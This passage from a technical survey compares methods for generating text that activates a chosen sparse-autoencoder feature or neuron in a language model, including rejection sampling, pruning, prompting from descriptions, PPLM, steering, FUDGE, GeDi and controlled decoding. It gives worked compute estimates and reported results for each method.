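### Why clustered firings change the numbers

The table assumes that a firing on one token does not make a firing on the next more likely. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the standard SAE training objective makes a similar assumption of independence over time. This assumption does not hold for language. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) reports that SAE features stay active across runs of tokens, and for longer in deeper layers. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that past feature activations help to reconstruct a model's later hidden states in natural text.

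Clustering doesn't change the total number of firings, but it concentrates them in fewer texts. If a feature fires on a fraction d of tokens, a 50-token text contains 50d firings on average. Let c be the average number of firings in texts where the feature fires at least once. The share of texts in which it fires is then 50d/c. When d is 1 in 10,000 and firings are independent, c is almost exactly 1. If c is 10 at the same d, the feature fires in 0.05% of texts, and the chance that at least one of 200 sampled texts activates it is only 9.5%. If the feature stays on for the whole text whenever it fires, c is 50 and it fires in one text in 10,000.

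Using the published firing rate to estimate the compute needed therefore gives too low a figure for a topic or language feature and about the right one for a feature that fires on one word. Sampling shorter texts can avoid some of the extra compute. If a topic is clear within ten tokens and lasts for the whole text, a 10-token text is almost as likely to activate the feature as a 50-token one, and generating it takes a fifth of the compute.

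A pilot sample can measure w directly, but a sample with no activations is weak evidence. If the feature fires in none of 200 texts, it could still fire in up to 1.5% of all texts generated the same way, at the 95% confidence level.

### Stopping weak samples early

Best-of-n finishes every text, even those that look poor halfway through. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, avoid this by dropping weak texts early. They start many more texts than a GPU has the memory to finish, for example 5,000. Each time the growing texts nearly fill the memory, the program scores them, drops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, and continues the rest.

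Sun and colleagues tested speculative rejection with reward models that score answers to instructions, so their results do not show how well it works on features. In one example with 1,000 answers, scores after 256 tokens correlated substantially with the final scores, and a perfectly placed cut-off at that point would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without losing the best answer. With the open model Llama 3 8B, ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one.

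The saving from pruning depends on partial scores predicting final ones, which they may not do for a sparse feature. Suppose the feature fires independently on 1 token in 10,000, and the program drops half of its 50-token texts after token 25. It keeps every text where the feature has already fired, but it can't identify the texts where the feature would fire later, so it loses half of those. Three quarters of the successes survive. The program also writes three quarters of the tokens, since every text gets 25 and half get another 25, so the number of successes per token is the same as without pruning.

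Pruning can help when a feature's pre-threshold score rises before the feature fires. A feature for naval history might score higher on a text about ships than on one about cooking, well before the trigger appears. If a feature fires on one word after almost any context, its score doesn't rise beforehand. Pruning also makes the outputs a biased sample, because it favours texts where the trigger comes early or the score rises before it.

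Other methods use partial scores differently. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) keeps the total compute fixed but uses more of it on some parts of the text than on others. Sequential Monte Carlo replaces low-scoring partial texts with copies of high-scoring ones. Both methods also need partial scores that help predict what comes later.

### Prompting with a description or examples

The other way to reduce the number of samples needed is to make each text more likely to activate the feature. If a researcher already has a description of the feature, a language model can write texts to fit it. This model need not be the subject model. Graham and colleagues tested GPT-4o in this role.

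In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often sentences written from an SAE feature's description activate that feature. They sampled 300 features per layer from two layers each of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, GPT-5.4 mini wrote ten sentences from the description alone, and a sentence succeeded if its highest activation exceeded half the maximum recorded on Neuronpedia. With Neuronpedia's default descriptions, written by GPT-4o mini, between 16% and 38% of the sentences succeeded, depending on the layer. Descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 raised this to between 35% and 56% on five of the six layers, but only to about 19% on the sixth.

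Only 0.5% of texts sampled without a prompt activate a 1-in-10,000 feature at all, so even a 16% success rate at half the maximum activation would be more than thirty times better. But the success rates are averages over features, and a wrong description can produce no successes. For example, one feature in Llama 3.1 8B fires on the word "Hates" in film titles, but GPT-5 described it as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s". A sentence written from that description, with the verbs "checks", "signs" and "sends", did not activate the feature.

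A description can also be too broad. Neuronpedia's description of one Gemma 2 9B feature referred to web development and programming instructions, and a sentence about an HTML button did not activate the feature. A description that named the Dart programming language and particular code libraries led to a sentence with an activation of 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6. In another case, none of the ten sentences produced from the description "references to naval ships and their specifications" succeeded. All ten succeeded after a revised description added the commissioning, cancellation and fate of Royal Navy ships.

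An incomplete description is harder to detect than failures like these, where the feature doesn't activate. If a description of the "example" neuron covers only English phrases that introduce examples, a generator may write a hundred sentences that all activate the neuron without ever using "ejemplo". The success rate shows that the described pattern is enough to activate the feature, but it doesn't rule out other patterns that also activate it.

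Selecting descriptions by activation can make them worse at capturing a feature's effect on the subject model's output. He and colleagues generated several candidate descriptions per feature, had a model write four texts from each, and trained their own description writer to prefer candidates whose texts reached high activations. When they raised the number of candidates from 2 to 10, the success rate rose steadily, but the descriptions captured the effect on output less well. They suspect that choosing descriptions by activation narrows their meaning.

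A researcher can instead prompt the generator with text known to activate the neuron or feature, such as the top-activating passages from a corpus. These examples keep exact wordings that a summary might lose. The generator also copies other traits that the examples share, so it helps to include passages from different sources and with weaker activations.

Prompting changes the sampling distribution from p(x) to p(x | prompt), so rejection gives a fair sample only of the prompted texts. Weighting each kept text by p(x)/p(x | prompt) can in principle correct for this if the researcher can compute both probabilities, but it cannot recover a trigger that never appears in the sample. Drawing some samples without a prompt, or prompting with several competing descriptions, gives missing triggers some chance to appear.

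If the subject model also generates the texts, a prompt that names the feature's topic can inflate the activations recorded during generation, so the activations need to be measured again on the finished texts without the prompt.

### Comparison with scanning a corpus

Scanning a corpus is rejection sampling with real text instead of samples from the prior. It is usually faster per token than generation, because the model can process a whole passage in one pass but generates new text one token at a time.

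A single batch of unprompted texts can serve thousands of features, as a scan can. Early stopping and prompting lose this advantage because they tailor the texts to one feature. But unprompted sampling is still slower than scanning, because the model has to write text that a corpus already provides. A feature that fires on 1 token in 100,000 would fire about 5,000 times in a scan of 500 million tokens, and a model would have to write about 500 million tokens to produce as many activations.

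Unprompted sampling is worth the compute when the goal is to study the model's own writing, such as its replies after a chat prefix, or when no suitable corpus exists. It also lets a researcher fix the start of a sentence and sample many endings to see which ones activate the feature, which a corpus rarely allows. For most other purposes, it makes sense to scan a corpus first, write a description of the feature from a varied set of passages, and test the description with prompted generation. This plan fails for a very rare feature with a wrong description, because unprompted samples almost never activate it and prompts based on the description produce the wrong kind of text. Finding text that activates such a feature takes a method that uses the activation to change the text, not only to score it.

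## Pushing the next token with gradients: PPLM

A gradient shows how to change a model's internal numbers so that a feature's activation rises. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) uses gradients to steer each token as the model writes. Its designers tested it on topic and sentiment, but they adapted it from a method that generated images for individual neurons.

### A sampler built for neurons

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) starts from a problem with the group's earlier method, which produced images with little variety. That method used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image, and searched for the list whose image most strongly activated a chosen unit in an image classifier. Searches from different starting points often ended at nearly the same image. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the images tended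 to be close-ups of a single plant against a green background. They resembled the training photographs that activated the unit most and missed the variety in the rest of the class.

The team's solution was to treat the task as sampling instead of maximising. If p(x) is the probability of an image and p(y|x) is the classifier's confidence that it shows y, the target distribution is proportional to p(x) · p(y|x). The sampler repeats the update

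x ← x + ε₁ ∇log p(x) + ε₂ ∇log p(y|x) + noise,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes. The ε₁ term makes the image more plausible in general, the ε₂ term makes it look more like y to the classifier, and the noise encourages variety. Without the ε₁ term, the procedure can produce unrecognisable images that the classifier labels with high confidence.

The best version applied this update to the generator's input and added a learned prior over those inputs. It moved between different images much faster than the earlier method. Because this version used almost no noise, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the prior.

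They also replaced the class with a hidden neuron, number 196 in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, which earlier work had identified as a face detector. The images included several types of human face, dog faces, and objects that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. A researcher wants this kind of coverage from generated text. However, this result comes from a vision model and consists of example images, with no measure of how complete the set is.

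### One token of PPLM

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. PPLM keeps the two gradients, one for the wanted property and one for plausibility. It writes from left to right and never revises a token, unlike the Langevin samplers that adjust a whole text at once.

PPLM steers a language model by editing its cache of keys and values, H, without changing its weights. At every layer, the model computes a key vector and a value vector for each token. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys and adds up the earlier values, weighted by how well their keys match. The cache stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them, and earlier text affects later predictions only through this cache.

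Suppose the text so far is "The potato" and the target topic is science. The attribute model, which measures how well the text fits the topic, can be as simple as a list of words such as "experiment" and "research". Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the language model gives to those words as the next token.

PPLM first runs the model forward to get the unmodified next-token distribution p. It then runs a backward pass to compute g, the gradient of the attribute score with respect to ΔH, a change to the cache that starts at zero. The update is

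ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ,

where α is the step size and γ controls how far the gradient's length affects the step. PPLM normalises each layer separately. It repeats the update 3 times per token for topics and 10 times for sentiment, and the edited cache produces a new next-token distribution, p̃.

Two safeguards keep the text fluent. The first is a penalty, inside the gradient, of 0.01 times the KL divergence between the modified and unmodified distributions. Before the first update the two distributions are identical, so the penalty only starts to act from the second update onwards. The other safeguard comes after the updates, when PPLM fuses the two distributions into one proportional to

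p̃(v)^w · p(v)^(1−w)

for each token v, with w between 0.8 and 0.95. This restrains the edit only slightly. With w = 0.9, a token that the edit has made 1,000 times more likely loses about half its probability before rescaling. PPLM then samples from the ten most likely tokens and moves to the next position.

The sentiment version uses a small classifier that reads the model's final-layer vectors, averaged over the text. The classifier needs a vector for the next token, which PPLM has not chosen yet. So PPLM averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by p̃, and feeds this average through the model as if it were a token's embedding. The average changes smoothly with the cache, so a gradient can pass through it.

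Replacing the attribute score log p(a|x) with β f(x) turns the distribution behind PPLM into the tilted distribution. PPLM does not sample from it faithfully, because its updates contain no noise and look at most one token ahead. The steering strength depends jointly on α, the number of updates and w, and no formula connects these to β. The outputs are therefore not a fair sample of the text that activates a feature.

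### Replacing the attribute model with a feature

No published work appears to have tried PPLM on a neuron or SAE feature in a language model. The closest is *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2025). They trained SAEs on the query vectors in one layer of Phi-3-mini, then used gradient steps on the SAE entries to change the style of feedback on student code. They used gradients because directly copying in the target style's average entries made the outputs less varied. The experiment doesn't test whether gradients can find text that activates a feature, because the goal was a style of output and they edited the SAE entries themselves. What follows is therefore reasoning from how PPLM works.

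The simplest substitution uses the feature's activation on the latest token as the attribute score. This doesn't work well because that token is already written. The gradient shows how to edit the cache so that the model processes that token differently, but the researcher wants to know which token should come next. The score has to be the feature's activation on the next token, which requires the averaged embedding from the sentiment version.

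Averaging embeddings works better for some features than for others. A trigger word with a probability of 1% contributes 1% of the average, so a feature that fires only on that word may hardly respond. The gradient may also point in the wrong direction, as it did for the BERT neuron that fired on "for" but not on tokens with similar embeddings. A French detector should be easier to activate, because many likely tokens can move the average towards French. For a narrow feature with known triggers, a word list would be a better attribute model, though it steers towards triggers the researcher has already found.

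The score should use the value before the threshold, u, because a thresholded activation gives no gradient while the feature is inactive. But u has no upper limit, so the gradient keeps pushing after the feature has fired strongly. One solution is to convert u into a probability,

p(a|x) = σ((u − η)/s),

where σ is the logistic function, η is the activation the researcher wants and s sets how gradual the transition is. The gradient of log p(a|x) is the gradient of u multiplied by (1 − σ)/s. This factor is close to 1/s while the feature is silent and falls towards zero once u is well above η.

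Normalisation can undo this. With γ = 1, which Dathathri and colleagues used for sentiment, every update has length α however small the gradient is. For topics, they divided by the largest gradient length seen so far, so weak gradients produced small steps. They did this because a topic word should appear at least once in a passage, but not at every position. The same reasoning applies to a sparse feature scored by its maximum activation.

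The feature's layer also matters. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the activation of a layer 12 feature on a given token depends on the cache in layers up to 12 but not in the layers above. Edits to the upper layers can change the activation only by changing which token comes next. Edits to layers up to 12 can also raise it directly, by changing how the model processes a given token.

### Activation that disappears on a clean re-read

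This direct effect is the main risk of using PPLM on a feature. An edited cache can hold values that no real text would produce, and the feature can respond strongly to them. The activation may then disappear when the unmodified model reads the finished text without those edits. For example, the BERT neurons that Baeumel and colleagues studied responded far more strongly to optimised vectors than to real words.

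PPLM's fluency safeguards do not prevent this. The KL penalty and the fusion step compare next-token distributions, so they penalise an edit only if it changes what the model is likely to write. If a feature has little influence on the next token, an edit can raise its activation with almost no penalty, and the text will look normal but contain no trigger. The edits also accumulate. In the topic version, PPLM edits the cache for the five most recent tokens at each step, so it may edit the same token's entries up to five times.

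The program solves the measurement problem by discarding the edited cache and scoring the finished text with the unmodified subject model, which takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to generate the text. PPLM also ranks several finished samples and keeps the best. This ranking should use the clean scores, because ranking by activations recorded during generation would favour the texts with the most inflated values.

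Re-reading a text with the unmodified model only detects failures. To make success more likely, the researcher can edit only the layers above the feature. The lower layers then process the real tokens exactly as the unmodified model would, so the activation recorded on each chosen token is already the clean value. This isn't possible for a feature in the last layer. For such a feature, the look-ahead step can process the averaged token with the unmodified cache, so that the gradient only rewards changes in the choice of token. Neither remedy has been tested on a feature.

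### Text that the feature causes

A simpler way to use a feature in generation is to clamp it, as *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes. At each token, the program encodes the model's activations with the SAE, sets the feature's entry to a fixed value, decodes the result, and passes it to the next part of the model. A related method, steering, adds the feature's decoder direction to the activations. Both methods show what the model writes when the feature is on, which can differ from the text that turns the feature on.

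Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) measured this difference in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They steered Gemma 2 2B with each feature of a 16,384-entry SAE at layer 12, generated 896 texts of 32 tokens per feature, and ran the texts back through the model without steering to see which features were more active than in unsteered text. One feature fires on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, and the features that rose most included ones for the number two and for the last digit of a year. The month feature was not among the top ten. They chose this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

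Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, took 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's decoder direction most strongly promotes. They gave each feature an input score, which measured how many of the tokens that activate it were on the list, and an output score, which measured how much amplifying it raised the probability of the listed tokens. Features rarely scored high on both. Input scores tended to be high in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third.

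The scores cover single tokens, so a feature that responds to a broad context could have a clear trigger but a low input score. Still, the examples match the month case. A layer-8 feature that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Strong steering with it produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Text that triggers the feature would contain "primary", but the steered text mostly contains the word that follows it.

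PPLM could also fail this way if its edits raise the feature directly. The model would then continue as if the trigger had already occurred, and PPLM would amount to clamping with more computation. Clamped text can still supply candidates, particularly for features that promote the same words or topics that activate them, as long as we keep only the texts that activate the feature when the unmodified model reads them.

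Chalnev and colleagues extended the idea by looking for steering directions whose text activates a chosen feature. They steered the model with 50,000 different directions, measured how each changed the activations of all 16,384 features when the model re-read the generated text, and fitted a linear map from direction to effect. The map then gives a direction for any target feature, with a correction for side effects common to most directions. They scaled each training direction to raise the model's cross-entropy by 0.5.

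They tested the targeted directions on nine topics, including London, weddings and anger. GPT-4o mini rated each text for relevance and coherence, and the two ratings were multiplied. At the best strength for each topic, the product averaged 0.36, against 0.13 for steering with the feature's own decoder direction. For London, it was 0.54 against 0.006. These ratings measure topic, not the activation of the target feature, but the method was fitted to re-read activations, so it is the closest of these approaches to a feature test. The method can also collapse at high strengths, where the London texts were all about fashion shows and art exhibitions.

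### Results on topic and sentiment

Dathathri and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-2, with and without cache edits and with and without ranking. Ranking meant generating ten samples, discarding repetitive ones and keeping those with the best attribute scores. Annotators judged whether each text matched the target and rated its fluency from 1 to 5. Each version had 420 texts across seven topics and 45 texts for each of two sentiments.

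| Version | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Correct sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2 with ranking | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Cache edits | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Cache edits with ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, almost all of the improvement came from the edits. For sentiment, ranking alone did about as well as the edits alone, because, according to Dathathri and colleagues, GPT-2 often writes text with the wanted sentiment anyway. Sparse features are more like the topics, since a model rarely writes text that activates a given feature unprompted, and they are much rarer than any of the topics. Even among topics, the success rate with edits and ranking ranged from 27% for military text to 69% for politics.

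The text also became repetitive when the steps were too large. With the prefix "The potato" and the science word list, it was fluent at the usual step size of 0.01, but at 0.05 it soon just repeated the word "experiment". Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), a blog post by members of the team, shows samples that start to repeat keywords at three times the usual step size. Stopping the edits after 20 tokens largely prevented this. For a feature scored by its maximum, the natural place to stop is the first token on which a clean reading exceeds η, since further repetition adds little to the score.

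Later comparisons were less favourable to PPLM. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the larger GPT-2 Large against its own method, which combines a model's predictions with those of models trained on wanted and unwanted text. GPT-2 Large continued neutral prompts positively 50% of the time. PPLM raised this to 53%, and the DExperts method raised it to 94%. PPLM also raised the perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) from 29 to 142, compared with 46 for the DExperts method. A few broken texts can inflate an average perplexity, so the typical PPLM text may be better than that figure suggests. PPLM barely lowered the average worst toxicity score, from 0.527 to 0.520.

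The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In the 2019 tests, a separate sentiment classifier rated 52% of GPT-2's texts as having the right sentiment, and 64% of the texts written with cache edits alone. Much of the success that human raters saw on sentiment came from ranking.

PPLM is also slow. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so each update adds the equivalent of three forward passes per token. With m updates, a token takes about 1 + 3m forward passes, or 10 for the topic settings and 31 for the sentiment settings, not counting the look-ahead step. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) reports that PPLM with 30 updates per token took about 80 minutes to generate 50 samples one at a time. Liu and colleagues ran PPLM on only a tenth of their toxicity prompts because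 of the compute required.

With 3 updates per token, PPLM must raise the share of texts that activate the feature at least tenfold to beat rejection sampling on compute. The topic edits raised the on-topic share only about fourfold, from 11% to 47%, so plain sampling with an equally reliable filter would have produced more on-topic texts for the same compute. For a feature that fires in 0.5% of sampled texts, PPLM would match rejection sampling at a clean success rate of about 5%. Prompting from a description did better than that in He and colleagues' tests, with far less compute per token, so PPLM makes most sense for features whose descriptions are missing or wrong.

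## Predicting from a partial text whether the feature will fire: FUDGE and beam search

PPLM looks at most one token ahead, but a trigger can take several words to set up. If a program could estimate from the first few words how likely the finished text is to activate the feature, it could steer towards the trigger from the start. *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a small classifier to make this kind of estimate. The method was tested on poetry, topic control and the formality of translations, but it has not been tried on a neuron or SAE feature.

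### Multiplying by the chance of success

Let h(x₁ … xᵢ) be the probability that a text starting with these i tokens will end up with an activation of at least η if the prior writes the rest. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each next token among the texts that succeed:

P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, f ≥ η) = p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) · h(x₁ … xᵢ) / h(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the program can multiply each candidate's prior probability by its value of h and rescale the products to sum to one. Suppose the feature is the "example" neuron and the model is about to start a sentence with one of three words.

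| Next token | Prior probability | Classifier's estimate of h | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.0060 | 20% |
| "For" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.0200 | 68% |
| "It" | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.0035 | 12% |

"For" becomes about 14 times more likely, although the neuron has not yet fired. The products sum to 0.0295, so without steering, about 3% of continuations from this point would activate the neuron.

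When the program repeats this step for a whole text, each value of h appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, so they cancel, leaving p(x) · h(x) / P(f ≥ η). For a finished text, h is 1 if the activation reaches η and 0 if it doesn't, so this is exactly the threshold distribution π_η. With a perfect classifier, FUDGE would produce the same fair sample as rejection sampling without discarding any texts. A real classifier only approximates h, so Yang and Klein warn that some outputs will lack the attribute. Removing the texts that fail a clean re-read doesn't restore the right proportions among the rest.

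### Training a classifier for a feature

Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 to train the classifiers for poetry and topics. To train one for a feature, the program would run each sampled text through the unmodified subject model and label it 1 if the feature's activation reaches η and 0 otherwise. Every prefix of a text then becomes a training example with the label of the whole text. Many texts would begin with "For", and given that prefix, a well-trained classifier would output the share of those texts that activated the feature.

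Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, prove that training on single outcomes like these leads to the same kind of solution as training on the true averages. The proof requires some technical conditions and assumes that the model being steered wrote the training texts. A researcher therefore can't simply add top-activating corpus passages as positive examples, because the classifier might learn to tell published prose from generated prose. It is safer to cut each passage off before its trigger and have the prior finish it many times. The prefix can come from anywhere, as long as the prior writes what follows and the program trains only on the part from the cut onwards.

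Most features fire so rarely that the labels are very unbalanced. If a feature fires in 0.5% of 50-token texts, 10 million samples contain about 50,000 firing texts, and a classifier that always predicts failure is 99.5% accurate. Yang and Klein left the classes unbalanced for their poetic-metre classifier, for simplicity, and expected that balancing them would help. The usual remedy is to keep all the firing texts and an equal number of the others, but this inflates the classifier's estimates. If w is the true share of firing texts and s is the output of the classifier trained on balanced data, the corrected estimate is

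h = s·w / [s·w + (1 − s)(1 − w)].

With w = 0.005, an output of 0.9 becomes 0.043 and an output of 0.99 becomes 0.33. The correction matters because FUDGE depends on the ratio between candidates, which here rises from 1.1 to nearly 8. A program that skips the correction will steer too weakly between promising tokens.

The classifier also needs the remaining length of the text as an input. If a feature fires independently on 1 token in 10,000 and 50 tokens remain, a token that fires the feature has h = 1 and any other token has h of about 0.005. Multiplying by h therefore raises the chance of firing at this position from 0.01% to about 2%. With ten tokens left, the chance is about 10%, and on the last token it is 100%, because every other candidate has h = 0. As a result, an exact sampler is equally likely to place the trigger at any position. A classifier without the remaining length can't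 do this, and many of its texts would end without the trigger. Yang and Klein handled the same problem in poetry by giving two of their classifiers the number of syllables left in the line.

Whether the feature is pushed to fire repeatedly depends on how the labels treat text in which it has already fired. If a text counts as a success when the feature fires anywhere, h is 1 for every candidate after the first firing, so it no longer affects how the prior finishes the text. For topics, Yang and Klein instead trained their classifier to predict whether a word would appear in the rest of the text, because they wanted the text to stay on topic. With a feature, such labels would steer generation towards a new firing after each one.

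Their topic classifier took the target word as an input, so one network could serve every word. A classifier for features could likewise take the feature's encoder direction as an input, and one pass through the SAE would label the same texts for all the features at once. This would spread the compute over many features. Without such sharing, the method takes a lot of compute for interpretability work. Cardoso and colleagues exclude methods that fine-tune a model from their comparison because each feature needs its own run, and the same objection applies to training a classifier for each feature.

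Yang and Klein mostly used small recurrent networks that read the raw text. It is unclear whether a network of that size could predict an SAE feature in the middle of a large model, especially if the feature responds to meaning more than to particular words. The classifier could also read the subject model's own vectors, including the feature's value before its threshold, but Yang and Klein's results give some reason for caution. On the poetry task, they gave PPLM predictors that read GPT-2's last hidden layer, and these were very poor at metre and rhyme, perhaps because that information is hard to extract from the last layer.

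### What the classifier adds to the activation itself

Without a classifier, a program could try each candidate token, measure the feature's activation, and favour the tokens that raise it. This method gives no guidance until the next token can complete the trigger. In the table above, the program would favour "example" over "instance" after "For", but it would not make "For" more likely.

Yang and Klein's topic experiment included a baseline with the same weakness. The task was to generate text about a topic, such as space or politics, from a list of its words. The baseline gave each listed word a fixed bonus when choosing the next token, while FUDGE used a classifier that predicted whether the words would appear later. Each method generated 420 texts of 80 tokens. To test whether the texts covered the topic beyond the list, Yang and Klein counted related words that were not on it.

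| Method | Related words per text | Distinct words as a share of all words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 37.1 |
| Fixed bonus for listed words | 0.14 | 0.16 | 33.8 |
| PPLM without ranking | 0.48 | 0.35 | 43.1 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 0.34 | 40.7 |

The fixed bonus often produced texts that just repeated the listed words. The method's texts still had lower perplexity than GPT-2's own, since repetition is easy to predict, but human raters gave them 2.5 out of 5 for fluency, against 4.2 for FUDGE's. Tuning the bonus on a separate topic did not prevent the problem. In that test, doubling the bonus from 4 to 8 cut the share of distinct words from 0.33 to 0.04. A feature that fires on a short list of words would probably cause the same failure if the program added its activation directly to the next-token scores.

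FUDGE's advantage over PPLM on related words was only just significant (p = 0.04), but raters judged 74% of its texts to be on topic, against 45% for PPLM. FUDGE took 15 minutes for all 420 texts, while PPLM took a few hours. In one text, about "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth", "Earth" was on the list and "ship" was not. Yang and Klein take this as an example of planning, because a mysterious ship leads easily to a mention of Earth. A single text is weak evidence for that, but the related-word counts also support it.

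In the harder poetry task, the model was given the first line of a Shakespeare couplet and had to write a second line that had the right metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded on 44% of 154 couplets, a fine-tuned GPT-2 on 21%, and plain GPT-2 and PPLM on none. The training texts contained essentially no correct couplets, so a single classifier for all three properties would have had almost no positive examples. Yang and Klein therefore trained one classifier for each property and added the logarithms of their outputs, which assumes that the properties are independent given the text so far.

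The same approach could help with a combination of features that almost never fire together in sampled text. It would be less reliable for closely related features, because their firings are not independent. The gain on poetry also came with less fluent text, as perplexity rose from 44 to 71.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still lists classifier guidance as one of the two main kinds of guided decoding, but its examples concern text attributes, helpful and safe replies, and code. Graham and colleagues review methods for activating chosen features, and they describe searches that edit a prompt but no prefix classifiers. The results above therefore suggest how FUDGE might behave on a feature, but they do not measure that behavior.

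### Triggers missing from the training texts

A classifier can only lead to triggers that its training texts contain. Suppose the "example" neuron also fires on "ejemplo", but all the firing texts in the training set are in English. The classifier would learn that texts that begin in Spanish do not activate the neuron, and FUDGE would write Spanish less often than the prior does, so drawing more samples would not uncover "ejemplo". Training on texts sampled from the prior gives some protection, because they include any trigger common enough to turn up, including ones the researcher doesn't know about. Training on passages the researcher has already collected doesn't give this protection.

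To save compute, Yang and Klein scored only the 200 tokens that the prior ranked highest, then sampled from the top 10 after reweighting. Scoring 400 tokens instead raised the number of related words from 0.59 to 0.61 per text, so the limit hardly mattered for topics. It would matter more for a rare trigger such as "exmaple".

A researcher can use labels to search for triggers other than a known one, such as the word "example". If the program labels a text as a success only when the neuron fires and that word is absent, the classifier learns what the other activating texts have in common. But this makes successes even rarer. If one activating text in twenty lacks the word, 50,000 successes shrink to 2,500.

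The classifier may not be worth training. Ten million 50-token texts, or half a billion tokens, already include about 50,000 texts that activate the feature, which is far more than anyone would read for most interpretability work. A classifier is more useful when the researcher wants many activating texts that also meet another condition, such as starting with a fixed opening or activating a second feature.

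### GeDi, DExperts and controlled decoding

FUDGE's classifier must process each of the 200 candidate tokens separately. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) avoid this by using a language model as the classifier. They fine-tune it on labelled texts with the label placed at the start, so that it learns to write either kind. At each step they run it twice, once with the wanted label and once with the unwanted one. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They then use Bayes' rule to estimate, for each token, how likely the text is to belong to the wanted class if that token comes next. GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) took 0.060 seconds per token on its own, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.1 with PPLM.

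Comparing two labels can also cancel out quirks of the training texts, which would matter for features. Krause and colleagues trained their model on positive and negative film reviews. When they generated text from it directly, it tended to turn any prompt into a film review. When they used it only to guide GPT-2, words typical of film reviews were about equally likely under both labels, so their effect largely cancelled. If a researcher collected firing and non-firing texts from the same sources, the quirks of those sources should cancel in the same way, which would reduce one cause of the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

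The DExperts method uses the same contrast with two separately fine-tuned models. Liu and colleagues multiply each token's probability under the base model by

(p⁺ / p⁻)^α,

where p⁺ comes from a model fine-tuned on wanted text, p⁻ from a model fine-tuned on unwanted text, and α sets the strength. For a feature, the two training sets would be texts that activate it and texts that don't. The experiments suggest that these sets could be small. With about 650 toxic comments, or 40,960 tokens, and as many tokens of non-toxic comments, fine-tuning took about three minutes on one GPU. The resulting models lowered toxicity about as much as GeDi did. A few hundred texts is a realistic number for a sparse feature, but toxicity shows up in many words of a comment, while a feature may depend on just one.

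Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al.) handles scores that vary in degree. It trains a scorer V to predict the average reward of the finished text if the base model continues from the current prefix, then multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), where λ sets the strength. With the activation as the reward, this resembles a token-by-token version of the tilted distribution, but the two can differ greatly for a sparse feature.

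Suppose that after a certain token the feature has a 1% chance of reaching an activation of 10 and otherwise stays at zero, and that λ and β are both 1. The average activation is 0.1, so controlled decoding multiplies the token's probability by e^0.1, or about 1.1. Sampling from the tilted distribution would instead require multiplying by the average of exp(f), which is 0.99 + 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 221. Averaging before exponentiating therefore gives very little weight to a small chance of a large activation. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than one defined on whole texts. A scorer trained on exp(βf) would account for these rare activations, but its training targets would be mostly 1 with a few enormous values, which are hard to learn. FUDGE's yes-or-no labels avoid that difficulty, though they discard the differences between activations above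 η.

Mudgal and colleagues also improved the training. They train the scorer to satisfy an equation in which the value of a prefix equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The scorer can learn from any text, including corpus passages, as long as the program can compute the base model's next-token probabilities. When the reward was response length, its predictions were much less noisy than those of a scorer trained as in FUDGE. The difference could well be larger for a feature, because FUDGE labels each prefix with the outcome of a single text, and nearly all of those labels would be zero.

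They also replaced the token-by-token reweighting with a choice between blocks. The program samples K continuations of M tokens, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats. With K = 6, this matched the length and KL divergence of ordinary best-of-50. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it clearly beat token-by-token control but did not match best-of-n. All these rewards describe whole responses. Length builds up gradually, so a partial text predicts it much better than it predicts whether a rare word will appear.

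### Beam search on the activation

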